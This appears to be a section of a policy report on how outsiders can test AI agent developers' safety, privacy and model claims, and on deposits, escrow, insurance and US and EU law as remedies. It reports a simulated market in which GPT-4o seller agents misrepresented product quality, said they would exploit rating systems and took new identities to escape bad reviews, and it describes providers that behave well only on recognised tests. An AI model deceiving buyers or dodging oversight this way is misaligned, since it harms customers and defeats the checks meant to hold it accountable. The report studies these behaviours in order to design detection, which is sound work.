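A developer's instructions and tools can change an agent's answers as much as a different model would. Miao and colleagues changed only the prompt or settings, and with the larger changes, such as a new persona or a long introduction, their test flagged GPT-6 Sol every time. A financial-news assistant might refuse to pick a number from 1 to 10 because its prompt limits it to company news.

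Such changes interfere less with tests that use factual questions. Fang and colleagues' test raised no false alarms in 30 honest trials across six configurations. But an assistant that looks up facts online might correct the errors that identify its model.

A tester can instead compare an agent with its own past behavior. Gao and colleagues suggest this for detecting changes in a service, and it doesn't require access to the genuine model. If the agent answers the same 50 questions very differently in June than it did in March, something has changed, and its March certificate may no longer apply. The test can't show whether the developer changed the model, the prompt or a tool, so the next step is to ask her.

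### Rerunning the guardrail

If a developer claims to use a public guardrail, anyone can run that guardrail on the answers they receive. An answer that the guardrail blocks contradicts the claim, because it shouldn't have reached the user.

Suppose the guardrail would block 5% of the agent's raw answers and the developer skips it half the time. Then 2.5% of the answers contradict the claim. If b is the share of raw answers that the guardrail would block and s is the share of answers for which the developer skips it, the chance of finding at least one contradiction in n answers is

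1 − (1 − b × s)^n

If b = 0.05 and the developer skips the guardrail half the time (s = 0.5), a tester needs 119 answers for a 95% chance of detecting the false claim. The number falls to 59 if the developer always skips it and rises to 598 if she skips it one time in ten.

A false claim about using a guardrail is harder to detect when the guardrail rarely blocks answers. If it blocks one answer in 1,000, testers would need almost 6,000 answers to catch a developer who skips it half the time. They can manage with fewer by asking questions that are likely to trigger the guardrail, such as obscure ones if it checks facts.

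Guardrails can also give different verdicts on the same answer, particularly if they use a language model or search the web. Suppose a second run of the guardrail flags 1% of the answers that passed the first. An honest developer would then have about a 70% chance of at least one contradiction in 119 answers, so the tester has to count contradictions rather than treat a single one as proof of skipped checks. In 600 answers, the honest developer would produce about 6 contradictions and the developer who skips half the checks about 18. A tester who accuses a developer only after finding at least 11 would wrongly accuse the honest one about 4% of the time and catch the dishonest one about 97% of the time.

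The method works only if the developer promises to block or mark flagged answers, not merely to run the guardrail. The tester also needs the same version of the guardrail with the same settings.

Rerunning the guardrail on final answers also can't show whether it checked the agent's tool calls, which users never see. If a developer switches off the check on outgoing emails, her agent's replies may look the same as before. A clean result therefore doesn't prove that the guardrail runs, and it is weakest as evidence for agents that work mostly through tool calls.

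### Looking for signs of leaked data

As Wu and colleagues point out, a relay can store every conversation while returning perfect answers.

Outsiders can compare a developer's privacy policy with the data its product visibly collects. For an extension, they can read the code or record its network traffic, list the data it sends, and look for each item in the policy. If a calendar tool sends the user's contacts and the policy mentions only appointments, the policy is incomplete. For a hosted agent, they can check the policy against the information it asks for in conversation and the permissions it requests. This comparison requires a policy, which many of the medical GPTs described earlier lacked.

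Such a comparison can't show what happens to data after it reaches the developer's server. To find out, a tester can plant marked data, such as an email address used nowhere else, by mentioning it to a single agent. If advertising arrives at the address, the data has leaked somewhere along the way.

A tester can check a developer's claim that it doesn't sell conversations by giving the agent a new email address in each conversation and waiting to see whether any of them receives a message. The test needs many addresses and can take months. Suppose a developer sells 10% of conversations, and one in five of the addresses sold receives a message within six months. Each planted address then has a 2% chance of revealing the sale, so the tester needs 149 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one message. The email provider or a service that the agent uses might also have leaked the address,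 so the tester should plant other addresses elsewhere for comparison.

Marked data can reveal only that someone used the information. If the developer secretly keeps all conversations or trains a model on them, a tester may never see any sign of it. A promise to delete data is just as hard to test. A tester can request deletion and then ask the agent what it remembers, but even if the agent remembers nothing, the developer may still have a backup.

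### Asking questions with known answers

Claims about ability are easier to test. Mittal suggests that before giving an agent a real contract, buyers test it on one whose correct summary they already know.

A handful of questions can expose only a very bad agent. Suppose an agent is advertised as 91% accurate but is actually 80% accurate. A tester could ask 100 questions and reject the claim if the agent gets 15 or more wrong. An agent that is 91% accurate would fail this test about 3% of the time, and one that is 80% accurate would fail about 92% of the time. Smaller exaggerations need much longer tests. If the true accuracy were 88%, the tester would need about 600 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the false claim.

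The questions also have to be hard enough to tell the models apart. Zhang and colleagues found signs that one reseller was answering requests for GPT-4o mini with Qwen2.5-7B, a small free model. The two models scored 44.6% and 42.9% on a set of difficult science questions, a gap too small for most testers to notice, but 14.4% and 3.3% on competition mathematics.

Test questions become less useful once a developer has seen them, because the developer can prepare the answers. A financial-news assistant is easier to keep testing, since companies publish new results every week and a tester can check its summaries against the official filings. For legal or medical agents, an expert may have to write and grade new cases, which costs far more than running the agent on them.

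An ability test like this would also have caught the Gemini resellers that passed the identity check. Most users care more about whether the answers are right than about which model gives them, so an ability test may be more useful to them than an identity test.

### Developers who recognise the tester

A dishonest developer can behave well whenever she suspects a test. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises well-known test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. The provider would get excellent scores while still giving its ordinary customers a cheap substitute.

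To make tests harder for a developer to recognise, testers can write new questions that look like normal use, as Fang and colleagues require for their method, and test from ordinary customer accounts. Testers can rerun a guardrail on any answer, so they could also check past conversations that users donate, with private details removed. The developer would have had no test to recognise in those conversations.

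Results also depend on when a test is run. Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model after 11 to 18 days, and seven had gained or lost a flag. If a developer uses a cheaper model one week in four, a single test at a random time has a 25% chance of falling in one of those weeks. With twelve tests at random times over a year, the chance that at least one does is 97%.

### False alarms

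A false accusation can ruin a small developer who has few other customers to vouch for her, so Fang and colleagues treat the false alarm rate as the most important measure of a test's safety.

As with marketplace scans, many accusations will be false if cheating is rare. When Zhang and colleagues tried one identity test on services whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. If a marketplace applied the test to 1,000 agents, of which 50 ran on the wrong model, the test would flag about 48 of those and about 29 honest ones, so nearly four in ten accusations would be false.

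Retesting the flagged agents would help a great deal if the errors were random. On average, fewer than one honest agent would fail twice, while about 45 of the 50 others would. But retesting wouldn't help an honest developer whose unusual prompt sets off the test every time, so she needs a chance to explain before anyone publishes the result. Testers can also limit the damage by reporting only what they measured. Wu and colleagues, for example, say that a relay's answers differed from the official ones, without accusing any provider of swapping models.

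### Who pays for the tests?

A published test result helps every user of an agent, including those who paid nothing for the test. Suppose testing the financial-news assistant properly costs $200 and the result is worth 10 cents to each of its 5,000 users. Together they would gain $500, but no single user would spend $200 to gain 10 cents.

The computing for a basic model check costs less than $1 per audit, so a marketplace with 10,000 agents could check all of them for under $10,000. Skilled people cost more, and they are needed to write good questions, investigate flagged agents and hear developers' objections. The marketplace is probably best placed to pay, because it can spread the cost over every listing and act on the results. But it may also earn money from the agents whose false claims it would expose, so outsiders should be able to repeat its tests.

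Commercial testers have begun to appear. Zhang and colleagues mention websites that check whether a service runs the model it advertises, and resellers that display a "model verification passed" badge. Wu and colleagues looked at such sites and found that their public descriptions omitted the error rates needed to interpret their scores. Outsiders can't rely on a badge unless someone has checked the tester's accuracy.

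Honest competitors have a motive to test safety claims too, since exposing a false one could bring them customers. But they also have a motive to exaggerate their findings, so a marketplace should repeat a competitor's test before acting on the results.

A bounty pays whoever proves a claim false. If a test costs $5 and catches 95% of false claims, and 2% of agents make false claims, a tester who picks agents at random spends about $263 for each success, so the bounty has to be larger than that. A tester could also win a bounty by luck, by repeating a test that wrongly fails honest agents about once in every 20 runs. The marketplace should therefore pay only after its own fresh test gives the same result.

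### Complaints, incidents and insiders

Complaints are weak evidence that a claim is false, but they can show where to test. If users of the financial-news assistant suddenly report more mistakes after 3 March, a tester can compare its answers from before and after that date. This takes much less work than testing every agent every week.

An incident report contains more detail, including what the agent did, which version was running, what harm followed and how the developer responded. It can warn people who have never used that agent. If an update to Loki made it approve every answer, one developer's report would alert everyone else who relies on it. Marketplaces would benefit from sharing these reports, because a developer removed from one marketplace can list the same agent on another. Developers will report their own failures more readily if doing so harms them less than being caught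 hiding them.

Insiders can reveal facts that testers can't learn by questioning the agent. An employee may know that the team switches the guardrail off at busy times, or that "deleted" conversations go to a storage account. The company that supplies the model can see which model the developer's account requests, and a buyer of the data knows who sold it. An insider may hold a grudge, so a tester should ask for evidence that can be checked, such as server logs or a dated invoice. But many agents have a single developer and no employees, so there may be no insider to expose a false promise about data.

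## Can deposits and guarantees make false claims unprofitable?

The developer who makes a claim could fund the bounty for showing that it is false. A truth warrant is a deposit that she posts to back a specific claim and loses if a challenger shows the claim to be false. An honest developer expects her money back, so the deposit costs her much less than it costs a liar.

### How a truth warrant works

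Van Alstyne (2023), in *Free Speech, Platforms, and the Fake News Problem*, proposed warrants as a remedy for misinformation. Applied to the financial-news assistant, his scheme would work like this:

1. The developer makes a factual claim that others can check, such as "this assistant never sends an answer that Loki has flagged", and posts $2,000 behind it for a fixed period.
2. Anyone may challenge the claim, including people who have never used the assistant. A challenger pays a modest fee, which covers the cost of judging the dispute.
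3. A randomly chosen jury of peers weighs the evidence.
4. If the jury finds the claim false, the challenger receives the deposit. If the jury finds it true, or nobody challenges it in time, the developer gets the deposit back.

Warrants are voluntary and can't cover opinions such as "the safest assistant on Telegram". Van Alstyne expects a separating equilibrium, in which only honest speakers post deposits and listeners learn to discount claims without them. He would set the deposit equal to the harm a false claim is likely to cause, which grows with the audience. Someone rich enough to keep paying for the same lie would face a higher price after each loss.

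An honest guarantee costs the developer something, although Van Alstyne describes it as costless. If she borrows the $2,000 at 10% interest, she pays $200 a year. If she also has a 2% chance each year of breaking the guardrail without noticing and losing a challenge, that adds an average of $40 a year. This second cost gives a sincere but careless developer a reason to check her guardrail after every update.

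### When does a lie stop paying?

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested warrants in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated online market where language models buy and sell products of high or low quality. The platform sets the prices, and buyers learn a product's quality only after paying. The deposit behind a claim of high quality is $8, and a challenge costs $1. The table shows what each side gains from a sale, in dollars.

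| Sale | Price | Cost to make | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, sold honestly | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Low quality, sold honestly | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Low quality, sold as high | 8 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Low quality, sold as high with a warrant, successful challenge | 8 | 2 | −2 | 3 |

Let p be the chance that a warranted lie meets a successful challenge. The seller then expects to earn 6 − 8p from the lie, compared with 4 from an honest high-quality sale. Lying pays less when

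6 − 8p < 4, or p > 1/4

The paper's appendix gives the same threshold. It also shows that a buyer gains from challenging whenever she thinks the chance of a lie is above one in eight, because she risks $1 to win $8.

But the threshold of one in four applies to a single product. A low-quality product costs half as much to make, so a seller with a fixed budget can make twice as many. Each dollar spent on low-quality products falsely warranted as high-quality earns 3 − 4p, and each dollar spent on honest high-quality products earns 1. If the seller can sell everything she makes and deposits don't come out of the same budget, she earns more by lying as long as p is below one half.

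A seller can also lie without offering a warrant, risking nothing and earning the full $6 if somebody buys the product. Warrants therefore deter lying only if buyers refuse products that claim high quality without one.

### What happened when AI agents traded

Lei and colleagues compared two versions of the market, one in which buyers could see only the sellers' ratings and one in which sellers could also attach warrants. They ran each version five times, for ten rounds each time. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played all ten sellers and all ten buyers.

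| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Honest high-quality sales | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Honest low-quality sales | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Low-quality products sold as high | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The share of sales that misrepresented the product fell from about 13% to 3%, yet apparently no seller lost a deposit. Multiplying the sales in the last column by the profits in the first table gives 364.6 × 4 + 83.0 × 1 + 14.0 × 6 = 1,625.4, exactly the profit that Lei and colleagues report. A single lost deposit would have made the reported profit lower. The remaining false claims must have had no warrant, or no buyer successfully challenged them.

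The sellers seem to have responded to the description of the penalty rather than to the penalty itself. Their instructions in the warrant market stated what a seller would lose by lying. A seller who cared only about profit would have told the same lies without a warrant, because buyers had far more money than they needed and bought everything on offer. Lei and colleagues acknowledge this in the appendix. The result is therefore better evidence of how GPT-4o reacts to rules than of whether the incentives work.

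Buyers bought every product in both markets, so sales were higher in the warrant market only because sellers listed more. By the paper's figures, sellers spent about 92% of their production budgets in the warrant market and 64% in the ratings-only market. The higher profits therefore don't show that buyers trusted the warrants.

Lei and colleagues then let the sellers talk to one another in a shared channel and posted bad news there. The table shows the average number of misrepresented sales per run.

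| News | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| An urgent loan payment | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Warrants made almost no difference under the price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants are weakest when competition squeezes profit margins, but the news of the price war did not change any prices or costs in the market. The result may be due to the wording of the news, or to chance, since the number of lies varied widely between the five runs.

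All three ratings-only markets in this table had fewer lies than the earlier market with warrants (14.0), so whatever caused the drop had a larger effect than warrants did. Either talking to other sellers or the bad news may have made the models more honest. The paper reports no runs with conversation alone, so its results don't separate the two.

In another set of ratings-only runs, the researchers asked every seller in every round how it would exploit weaknesses in the rating system. All the sellers said they would switch to low quality in a final round, and 63% of the answers favoured returning under a new identity to escape bad reviews. About 43% favoured selling low quality at the start, before buyers had any ratings. The questions were leading; for example, the one about new identities told every seller that it had many bad reviews because of past fraud, whether or not that was true.

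The sellers' actions in these runs are better evidence. Per run, they took new identities about 11 times and listed an average of 131.6 misrepresented products, almost three times as many as in the ratings-only market. Lei and colleagues don't explain this difference, which is much larger than the reduction they attribute to warrants. The size of the warrant effect is very uncertain, given so much variation and only five runs per version. Another model might also behave differently, as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did in the simulated second-hand market.

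### What happened with human buyers

*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports that deposits limited deception in an earlier experiment with human buyers, which had 250 participants and about 5,000 rounds of sales. The team's draft working paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), appears to describe the same experiment in more detail.

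According to the draft, half the participants shopped in a market with ratings only, and the other half shopped in one where sellers could also offer warrants. In each of seven rounds, a participant could buy up to three products from seven automated sellers with different strategies. For example, one seller was always honest, and another was honest for two rounds and then cheated until it made a sale. A perfect judge settled every challenge.

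People were willing to pay for warrants. Warranted products sold more often than unwarranted ones despite costing 20% more, and they made their first sale about 3.3 rounds sooner. Warrants could therefore help a new developer who has no ratings yet.

Even so, buyers in the warrant market were worse off. They had the same budget as the other group but faced higher prices, so total sales were 11.4% lower. Some buyers also challenged true claims and lost their fees. The draft reports that false claims became less common, but a note beside that sentence says the result still needs statistical testing.

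In the draft's version, the sellers followed scripts, so they couldn't decide that a lie had become too risky. (Lei and colleagues describe the sellers as language models.) The deposit was also too small to meet the draft's standard that a liar must lose money when caught. A seller who made a low-quality product for $2, sold it for $12 and lost the $8 deposit still made $2. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what buyers will pay for than about whether deposits deter lying.

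### How large a deposit does a safety claim need?

In both experiments, buyers learned a product's true quality right after they bought it. A lie about whether Loki ran is much harder to catch, and the harder a lie is to catch, the larger the deposit has to be:

deposit > gain from lying / chance of losing a challenge

In TruthMarketTwin, a lie earns $2 more than an honest high-quality sale. The assistant's developer in an earlier example saved $100 a month by leaving the fact-checker off, and we can use that amount as her gain.

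| Chance of losing a challenge | Deposit if lying gains $2 | Deposit if lying gains $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | $8 | $400 |
| 1 in 20 | $40 | $2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2,000 | $100,000 |

Deposits therefore work best for claims that outsiders can already test. If a monthly test of which model an agent runs on catches 95% of false claims, a deposit of about $105 is enough to cancel a $100 gain from lying. For a promise never to copy users' conversations, the chance of getting caught may be so close to zero that no realistic deposit would deter a liar.

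The gain from a false claim also grows with the number of users. A $2,000 deposit may deter a developer with 100 users but not one with 100,000, since one false line on a profile reaches every user. A marketplace could follow Van Alstyne's suggestion and require a larger deposit as an agent becomes more popular.

A large deposit also makes false claims easier to catch, because it rewards people for finding them. In the earlier bounty example, where 2% of agents made false claims, any deposit above about $263 would cover a tester's costs. But if deposits cut that share to 0.2%, finding each false claim would cost about $2,630, and testers may give up, which would make lying safer again. To keep false claims very rare, a marketplace may have to keep paying for some random tests itself.

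### Disputed evidence and unreliable judges

A guardrail's verdicts can vary, so a few flagged answers won't settle a challenge. A warrant should therefore specify the test in advance, including the version, the settings and the number of flagged answers that would prove the claim false.

Challengers can also invent evidence. A rival could edit a transcript to add an answer that the assistant never gave. If the assistant signed every answer, a jury could recognise an altered one. But signatures don't help with claims about what happens on the developer's server, where the developer controls nearly all the evidence.

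*Blunt Honesty, Incentives, and Knowledge Exchange* (2016) proposes a way to make false accusations less tempting. A buyer and an expert both leave deposits with a paid judge, and if the expert's answer is wrong, the expert's deposit goes to charity. The buyer gets her deposit back for reporting whether the answer was right, so she has no financial reason to lie. But if she can't tell, she may make up evidence to recover her deposit, and the judge has to catch this. The arrangement also gives up the main advantage of a truth warrant, which is that strangers earn money by finding lies.

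Mistakes by judges matter more as deposits grow. If a jury wrongly sides with a share e of the people who challenge honest developers, a false challenge is profitable when

e × deposit > challenge fee

With TruthMarketTwin's $8 deposit and $1 fee, false challenges are profitable only if the jury is wrong more than one time in eight. Raising the deposit to $2,000 and the fee to $50 lowers that threshold to one time in 40. A $250 fee would bring it back to one in eight, but few ordinary users would risk $250 on a complaint about a chatbot.

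The judge may also be biased. A marketplace that earns commission from a popular agent has a reason to reject challenges against it, and one that keeps the challenge fees has a reason to encourage disputes. Randomly chosen jurors have neither incentive, but they may not understand server logs. Van Alstyne cites research in which panels of ordinary people reliably identified misinformation, but that is a simpler task than interpreting logs.

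A developer who lies may also try to get her deposit back. If she expects to be exposed, a friend can challenge her first, win the $2,000 and return it to her. To prevent this, the marketplace could give the challenger only half the deposit and use the rest to compensate users. The developer would then lose at least $1,000 however she arranged the challenge. But if it takes a $2,000 loss to deter her, she would now have to post $4,000.

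### Developers who can't afford a deposit

An honest hobbyist who offers a free agent may not have $2,000 to set aside. If users come to distrust every agent without a warrant, they will avoid hers along with the dishonest ones. A large company can easily post the same amount, so its warrant may reflect its wealth as well as its honesty.

A marketplace could reduce this disadvantage by asking new developers for small deposits at first. A developer might post $50 while her agent has 20 users and add to the deposit from later income. Van Alstyne would also let people stake followers or reputation points instead of money, but a new developer has few of either.

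### Escrow in live markets

Agent marketplaces have begun to offer escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's payment until the seller delivers. Unlike a truth warrant, escrow costs a cheating seller only the payment for that job.

The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a test version of a marketplace for agents on 30 June 2026. In its announcement, quoted in The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), OKX promises escrow for complex jobs and instant payment for standard ones. The company says its payment system covers price quotes, escrow, settlement and disputes. Escrow and dispute resolution may not have been available at launch, because the news report *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers* describes them as coming soon. According to The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact*, its partner GenLayer is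 contributing technology for resolving disputes.

Escrow can deter some false claims. Suppose an agent charges $5 for a report and saves 10 cents by skipping a promised fact-check. The agent's expected loss exceeds the saving if the buyer has more than a 2% chance of proving the check was skipped before the $5 is released. But escrow usually ends soon after delivery, so a buyer who discovers months later that the developer sold her data has no payment left to withhold.

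Dispute rules may also fail to cover false safety claims. Abba Baba, a small agent marketplace, lists three grounds for a dispute in its *Dispute Resolution* guide: the result never arrived, it was malicious, or it was completely irrelevant to the request. If an agent delivers a good report but skipped the fact-check, none of these grounds applies. The marketplace's staff review every dispute during its test phase.

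### Staked evaluators and collateral

Escrow for complex work needs someone to decide whether the work is good enough. A staked evaluator is a judge who also posts a deposit and loses it for a bad decision. The evaluator's expected loss has to exceed any bribe. If a developer would pay $2,000 for a favourable verdict and a review panel catches half of all corrupt verdicts, the evaluator needs more than $4,000 at stake, and someone still has to check the panel's decisions.

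Blockchain developers are discussing such arrangements in a forum thread on *ERC-8183*, a proposed standard for hiring agents. In a related proposal called Agent Assurance, an agent's provider locks up collateral, and a client can claim against it if the job goes wrong. This is closer to a truth warrant than ordinary escrow, because the collateral can be larger than the price of the job.

A client who hires a chain of agents would need separate protection from each provider. If the first agent's bad work passes inspection and causes the second to fail, the client claims against the second provider's collateral. The *ERC-8183* thread also covers cases where an evaluator loses a deposit for a bad decision. One participant would let the client use the loss as evidence but would not pay the claim automatically, because evaluators can lose deposits for different reasons.

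### Could insurance replace the deposit?

Insurance could help developers who can't afford a large deposit. If an honest developer has a 1% chance each year of owing users $100,000, an insurer could cover her for $1,000 a year plus its costs and profit. She wouldn't have to lock up $100,000, and the insurer would pay injured users.

But if the developer's premium stays the same whether or not she runs the fact-checker, she has less reason to run it. An insurer can test agents before covering them, for instance against the AIUC-1 standard, charge more for risky ones, and make developers pay the first part of any loss. An insurer that earns a few hundred dollars a year from a small developer, though, can't spend much on testing her agent.

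Deliberate lies are harder to insure against. A policy that covers them lets the developer lie at the insurer's expense, but one that excludes them may leave a deceived user with nothing. A surety bond can avoid this problem. The company that issues the bond pays the user and then recovers the money from the developer, so the developer still bears the cost of the lie if she can pay.

Insurers also have little reason to test for harm that users never notice. If a developer copies users' conversations and nobody finds out, nobody files a claim, and the agent looks safe to insure.

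## What do consumer law and marketplace duties do about false safety claims?

Consumer law applies to any business that makes a claim, not only to developers who choose to post a deposit. An investigator can also demand server records that an outside tester would never see. But the law deters a developer only if an authority is likely to notice her, find her and collect from her, and all three are harder when her business is small.

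### When a false claim is illegal in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that acts against deceptive business practices. Under its policy statement (FTC, 1983), a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled. It presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety are material.

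The promise that Loki checks every answer would fail this test if Loki were switched off, because users could reasonably take the promise literally and the FTC counts failing to perform a promised service as a form of deception. "The safest assistant on Telegram" is harder to challenge, because the agency generally ignores exaggerations that ordinary buyers don't take seriously. However, it did act against the seller of a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle", because buyers might have believed the claim.

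An honest developer can also break this rule. If reasonable buyers could read a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Suppose the developer writes "verified answers" and means only that Loki ran. Many users would take this to mean the answers are correct, but Loki misses about a fifth of false ones. A small-print explanation might not help her, because people often read only the headline.

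The FTC is more hesitant to act when a product is cheap, frequently bought and easy to judge, because its sellers want customers to come back. Users can't judge a hidden guardrail, so that reasoning doesn't apply to it.

### Evidence has to come first

A seller also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and a seller who writes "tests prove" must have the tests. Under the FTC's policy on advertising substantiation, how much evidence is enough depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts consider reasonable.

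Claims about safety features must meet a higher standard. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires scientific evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The decisions behind this notice involved products such as car brakes and health supplements, so the evidence a guardrail would need is not settled.

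This rule also covers a developer who sincerely believes that Loki checks every answer. If she has never tested this, she has no basis for the claim. Evidence she collects after making the claim doesn't excuse her, although the FTC may drop a case if the claim proves true. Approval from an industry body doesn't automatically protect her either.

The rule also makes it easier to challenge claims about practices that outsiders can't observe. Outside testers can rarely disprove a developer's promise to delete conversations, but the FTC can formally demand the developer's evidence and treat the lack of it as a violation. Users and competitors can't sue under the FTC Act, though many state consumer laws let users bring their own cases.

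### Accuracy, safety and a robot lawyer

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was over 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned only for academic writing, and it was right about 53% of the time on other kinds of AI-generated text. Testing the tool on 20 AI-written marketing texts would have been enough to reveal the problem, because a detector that is 98% accurate would almost always get at least 17 right, while one that is 53% accurate would do so about three times in a thousand.

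Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025) dates the final order to 28 August 2025. The order bars Workado from making such claims without evidence. The company must also keep its evidence, email eligible customers and report to the FTC for four years. The version published for comment would have required Workado to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, which is close to the listing Mittal proposes.

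Evolv's case concerned safety claims for its AI-powered scanners, which the company advertised would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. More than 800 American schools used them. The FTC alleged that a scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. When the school made the system more sensitive, half of its alarms were reportedly false. The 2024 settlement banned unsupported claims and let some schools cancel contracts that would otherwise have run for years. Commissioner Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but opposed the right to cancel. A right to cancel would do little for users of a free AI agent, who have no contract to cancel.

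DoNotPay is the closest of these companies to an agent developer. It sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC (2025) alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its work. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop comparing its service to a real lawyer unless it had evidence.

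All three companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. It therefore remains unclear how much testing would have been enough.

### The Rytr reversal

Rytr sells an AI writing service whose uses included drafting customer reviews. In December 2024, the FTC banned the company from offering any service for generating reviews. The White House then told the agency, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, to reconsider orders that unduly burden AI innovation, and the only two commissioners voting cancelled the ban.

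The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives legal as well as political reasons. The original complaint alleged that Rytr supplied a means of deception, but not that anyone had published a false review or that Rytr knew of customers doing so. The tool also had legitimate uses, such as drafting a review for a real customer to edit.

The FTC had not accused Rytr of lying about its own product, and the same order cites DoNotPay as the kind of case the agency will continue to bring. The reversal therefore makes little difference to a developer who advertises a safeguard that doesn't exist, but it may matter more for marketplaces. Under the order's reasoning, a marketplace that only hosts a developer's false claim is hard to hold responsible unless it knows, or has reason to know, that the claim is false. But a marketplace that adds its own "safety checked" badge without checking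 anything is making a claim itself.

### Cases in 2026, and what they deter

The most relevant recent case is against Air AI, which sold business coaching and what it called "conversational AI". The FTC (2025) objected to claims that the product could replace human customer service staff and earn buyers large sums. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the case as being about the marketing of agentic AI, though much of it concerned promised earnings and refunds.

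Air AI settled with the FTC in March 2026. The FTC announced an $18 million judgment but suspended most of it because the company and its operators couldn't pay. They have to pay $50,000 and may no longer sell business opportunities. A deposit avoids the problem of a developer being unable to pay, because the developer hands over the money before anything goes wrong.

In May 2026, the FTC also settled with Cox Media Group. *FTC Settlement Highlights Risks of Deceptive AI Marketing Claims* (Gordon and Lawrence, 2026) says that Cox wanted customers to believe it was behind the adverts that seem to follow a private conversation, and that the FTC disputed this. The FTC accused Cox of overstating how much it could learn about people, the opposite of a false privacy promise. None of these cases was against a marketplace for agents.

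A small developer is very unlikely to be the FTC's next target. DLA Piper (2026) counted three FTC cases over deceptive AI marketing filed between April 2025 and February 2026. ClawHub alone listed about 52,700 tools by May. Even if all three cases had been against tools on ClawHub, each tool would have had about a 1 in 17,600 chance of facing one. The developer who saves $100 a month by leaving her fact-checker off would have gained $1,000 over those ten months. At those odds, only a penalty above about $17.6 million would have outweighed the gain.

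This calculation is too pessimistic for a popular agent, since regulators don't choose targets at random and state authorities bring cases too. It is probably about right for an assistant with 200 users. For developers of that size, the law's main effect may be to give marketplaces, payment companies and business customers a standard to write into their contracts.

### European rules on misleading claims

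In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans businesses from misleading consumers. A claim is misleading if it gives false information or presents true information deceptively, and in either case is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made. The directive specifically covers claims about a product's risks and test results.

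Some practices are illegal whatever their effect on buyers. They include displaying a quality mark without authorization and claiming that a public or private body has approved a product when it hasn't. A developer who copies a certifier's badge onto her profile therefore breaks the law even if it doesn't influence any user.

Courts and authorities can also require a business to prove its factual claims, and can treat a claim as false if the proof is missing or inadequate. As in the United States, this moves the burden of proof to the business, which holds the server logs. Since 2022, consumers harmed by an unfair practice have also had a right to remedies such as compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract.

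These rules apply only to traders, meaning people acting for business purposes. A student who publishes a free skill for fun is probably not a trader, but may become one after adding a paid version.

### Who is behind the listing

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to obtain a trader's name, address, contact details, proof of identity, payment account and any company registration number before the trader can offer anything to EU consumers. The trader must also promise to offer only products that comply with EU law. The marketplace must make its best efforts to check that the information is reliable, and must show buyers the trader's name and contact details.

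This helps injured users find the developer, but the marketplace isn't required to test whether the agent does what she claims.

The duty applies only to platforms where consumers can conclude contracts with traders, so a directory that just links to free code may fall outside it. Marketplaces with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million are also generally exempt, unless they reach a very large audience. An open registry run by a few people could therefore be exempt even if it lists tens of thousands of skills.

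### When a European user can claim damages

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, including software that runs on the developer's server. An injured person has to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her a loss, but not that the developer was careless.

The directive covers only some losses:

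| What the agent does | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Gives dangerous medical advice that injures the user | Yes, including medically recognised psychological harm |
| Overheats and ruins the user's home boiler | Yes, as damage to property |
| Wipes the user's family photos | Yes, as loss of data |
| Wipes a freelancer's client files | No, because she uses the data for work |
| Misreports a company's profit, so the user loses €5,000 on its shares | No, because the loss is purely financial |
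| Passes on a private conversation | No, unless it leads to a loss that is covered |

The directive therefore does not cover many of the harms discussed so far, such as stolen money, bad summaries and the sale of users' conversations. Users would have to rely on contract, consumer or data protection law for those.

For covered losses, a false safety claim can help the user's case. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts consider how the seller presented it, so a developer who advertises a guardrail raises that expectation. Courts can also order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if she refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the user may need to show only that a defect is likely.

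This law exempts free, open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. The exemption protects many hobbyists, but their users have no claim under this law.

A marketplace can be liable instead of a developer only if the user cannot identify a responsible business in the EU and the marketplace presented the agent in a way that would make an average consumer think that the marketplace, or someone under its control, supplied it. Even then, the marketplace can avoid liability by naming a responsible EU business, or whoever supplied the agent, within a month of the user's request. A marketplace that clearly displays each developer's name and keeps good records therefore faces little risk of liability, even if the developer is overseas and unresponsive.

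### Who falls outside the new AI laws?

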